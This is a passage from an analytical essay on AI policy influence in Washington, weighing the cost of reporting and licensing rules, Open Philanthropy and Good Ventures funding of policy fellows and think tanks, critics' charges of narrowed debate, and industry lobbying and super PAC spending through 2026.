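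Reporting would have cost a company a tiny fraction of the price of a reportable training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations per second and run at 35 per cent of full speed, would take about 79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost nearly $160 million. The Commerce Department's estimate for its proposed rule came to about 330 hours of staff time a year for each of 15 companies. At $200 an hour, each would spend $66,000 a year, or about 0.04 per cent of the cost of the run.

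Anyone who can afford the training run can afford the report, so a reporting requirement could hardly keep a newcomer out. Even if cheaper computing cut the cost of the run to $20 million and the threshold stayed the same, reporting would cost only a third of one per cent of that. Levine's reply holds for reporting, although the burden on the richest companies was too small to be a strong argument for the requirement.

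Cruz raised a better objection to reporting when he wrote that officials close to the dominant companies might receive developers' "sensitive proprietary data". A former OpenAI employee in government could learn a rival's training plans. The legal limits on disclosure help, but the official would still know those plans if they later took another job in the industry. Rules on where officials may work after leaving government would deal with this without ending the reports.

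Licensing is different because its main burden is delay and uncertainty. A company with an established product can keep selling it while a regulator examines the next one, but a new company may have nothing to sell until it gets a license, and its investors must accept the risk that it never will. Exempting small models doesn't solve this, because a small company that wants to compete with OpenAI has to build a large model, which would need a license.

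The details of a proposal can make this worse. The licensing proposal from spring 2023 covered anyone with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that many would cost about $30 million, which a well-funded start-up or a large university might spend. Levine's reply would not have applied to these smaller buyers.

The proposal also set lighter conditions for releasing a model through a website than for publishing its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models they keep private, while Meta, a much richer company, was publishing its models' weights in 2023. A licensing law on those terms could have burdened Meta and still helped the firms close to the foundation. The safety reason for the distinction was sincere, and the foundation had held a similar view for years. In 2017 it wrote that it disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing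 AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might turn out to be important.

Raji's argument is sound for licensing, but it identifies a drawback of the policy without showing that the policy is wrong. Governments license drugs and nuclear plants even though licensing favours big firms, because they think the danger justifies it. Training costs already keep most companies from building frontier models, so a licence would add to an existing barrier. A regulator could also refuse a licence to Anthropic or OpenAI.

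The timing is evidence against a profit motive. The foundation was funding work on AI risk by 2015, six years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and in 2019 it wrote that it was concerned heavy regulation might be premature. Shared beliefs explain both the grants and the personal ties more easily than a plan to make money does. But conflict-of-interest rules exist because people with a stake in a company often sincerely believe that what suits the company is right, so Muehlhauser's board seat could be a problem even if he was sincere.

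### Whether the money narrowed the debate

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon wrote in Politico that the foundation's network was pushing Washington towards AI's long-term risks, "a focus critics fear will divert Congress from more immediate rules". He added that those rules would "tie the hands of tech firms", so on this view the distraction would benefit the companies even if nobody intended it. *Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles*, an index that a reader compiled for the forum LessWrong, describes Bordelon's beat as tech industry lobbying, which may explain why he approached the foundation as one more Silicon Valley interest. In his newsletter interview of 18 December 2023, he likewise objected to the network's links with effective altruism and to the foundation's money, but not to think tanks being close to government.

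Critics had some evidence that the debate had narrowed. The fellowship's early notices asked for people who shared the foundation's priorities, and Alstott's recommendations to the Senate left out privacy, discrimination and jobs. Several critics in Politico's reports would not give their names, possibly because they feared losing funding, although people in Washington often ask for anonymity for ordinary reasons.

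The evidence that present harms lost attention as a result is much weaker. Biden's order covered privacy, consumer protection and workers as well as catastrophic risk. Cruz thought the White House science office was too aggressive about algorithmic discrimination, which suggests that catastrophic risk had not pushed the subject aside. Congress might have spent its time differently without the fellows, but it had passed neither a licensing law nor a broad law on present harms, and opposition from companies explains both failures at least as well as a shortage of attention does.

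The public also seems to have stayed focused on present harms. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had blamed distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The American Prospect (2026) offered a simpler guess, that the industry had told people AI would take their jobs and double their power bills. Neither explanation is proven. But if people are worried about jobs and power bills, the foundation's money has not replaced those concerns with fear of extinction.

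A conservative group, the Bull Moose Project, published a much larger figure in 2026. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, which called the coverage deceptive, a New York Post article about "AI doomerism" reported the group's claim that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. By the group's own count, only about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the total, went to candidates, politically active nonprofits that hide their donors, and AI safety organisations. The rest presumably includes health programmes and other causes unrelated to AI.

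The foundation's general defence was that it funds people who disagree with it. Muehlhauser argued this in November 2024, replying to complaints from effective altruists and others worried about AI. He said the foundation was happy to work with people highly critical of it, and that it had given far more to global health than to AI. He later posted about 30 examples, collected by a colleague, of foundation staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. They included a critique of Anthropic's research, experts' grades of the companies' safety practices for a public index, and signatures on an open letter asking companies to let employees warn the public about risks. He withdrew two examples by journalists whose publication the foundation had never funded.

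The list is good evidence that people could take the foundation's money without having to defend OpenAI or Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of how common such criticism was, because Muehlhauser called it a convenience sample and six of the links lead to one researcher's posts. It also doesn't answer the charge about silence, because someone who attacks OpenAI for being careless about catastrophe agrees with the foundation. A harder test of that charge is what happens to a grantee who says the foundation has its priorities wrong.

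One critic in that exchange accepted that the foundation itself tolerated such people, but thought this was "much less true" of Good Ventures, which funded most of the grants. He guessed that public criticism of Moskovitz could make a grant less likely, but gave no example of anyone who had lost funding this way. He also estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95 per cent of the funding that the foundation directed. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, especially for AI governance, and the critic accepted that the share there might be much lower.

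Muehlhauser did confirm that Good Ventures had told the foundation it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said that his team recommended such work to other donors and that the work lacked good proposals, not money. Even so, a conservative group considering the field had to find out which donors would consider it, while other groups could rely on the largest one. This limit is better documented than any case of a researcher being punished for dissent.

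In a later post, Muehlhauser unintentionally supported the critics' account of how the network operates. Arguing with allies who wanted louder public campaigns, he wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including chip export controls and the AI safety institutes, had come from dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He saw quiet work by a small group as an effective way to get good policies, but Bordelon's sources disliked that approach.

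### The industry's own spending

In February 2024 Politico reported that two nonprofits concerned about human extinction from AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy, had begun lobbying Congress directly with backing from wealthy technology donors. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, the charity linked to the Action Fund. Lobbying went further than the work of Horizon, which says it takes no policy positions, or RAND, which presents its work as research. It was also easier to follow, because lobbyists must register and file quarterly reports, while a congressional fellow's memos stay private.

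Lobbyists sometimes educate Congress without asking for votes. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Varun Krovi, who headed government relations at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that educational campaigns build trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called educating Congress "the primary thing that we do". Both the industry and its critics used this method, which closely resembles what a fellowship does.

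The industry had far more lobbyists. More than 550 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2024, up from 460 in all of 2023, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, though the count includes think tanks as well as companies.

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all subjects | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND | $26 million to $30 million | 2023 |
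| Good Ventures' gift to Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| OpenAI's lobbying | $380,000 | 2023 |
| OpenAI's lobbying | $1.13 million | 2024 |
| AI lobbying, all organisations | $130 million | 2025 |
| Raised by Leading the Future, a super PAC | $125 million | By the end of 2025 |
| Raised by Public First Action | $80 million | By the end of June 2026 |

The 2022 figure comes from the Lazzaro newsletter, and the OpenAI figures come from the Center for AI Policy's *AI's lobbying surge and public safety*. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reported the record of $130 million and new highs for both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026. Companies disclose their total lobbying spending without breaking it down by subject, so any figure for AI alone is approximate.

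Defenders of the foundation often point out that the industry spends more, which is true overall but less so for 2023. That year Good Ventures gave Horizon about 31 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying. Its gifts to RAND and Horizon came to at least $37 million, more than half of what the five biggest technology companies had spent on lobbying on all subjects the year before. The sums paid for different things, and some of the RAND money went to a graduate school and biosecurity. But the foundation was one of the largest funders of AI policy work in Washington, at a time when the field was small and few people in Congress knew the subject.

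By 2026 that was no longer so clear, because the industry had started spending on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Meta is funding its own super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google back another in California's legislative races.

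Advocates of stronger AI oversight have company money too. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and stronger oversight, received $20 million from Anthropic, its only disclosed donor in February 2026, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group. Anthropic restricted its gift to educating the public about AI policy, but the group is also tied to three political committees, and a restricted gift frees other money for them. Carson said employees of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind had also donated. Because the group does not publish its donors, outsiders cannot tell whether Moskovitz is among them.

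This split changes the argument about self-interest. In 2023 critics could say that "the AI companies" wanted regulation to protect themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the main examples. Now a co-founder of OpenAI funds one side and Anthropic funds the other, and a campaigner told The American Prospect that no two super PACs hate each other more. Evidently not everyone at the front of the industry expects to profit from strict rules. The narrower suspicion about Anthropic has grown stronger, because the company with the closest ties to the foundation now openly spends money to promote the kind of oversight that the foundation's grantees recommended.

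Leading the Future's organisers have also used their opponents' influence to justify their own fundraising. In Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, they describe a "vast force" trying to slow down AI and present their group as the "counterforce". The group had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while Public First Action had raised nearly $50 million by February 2026.
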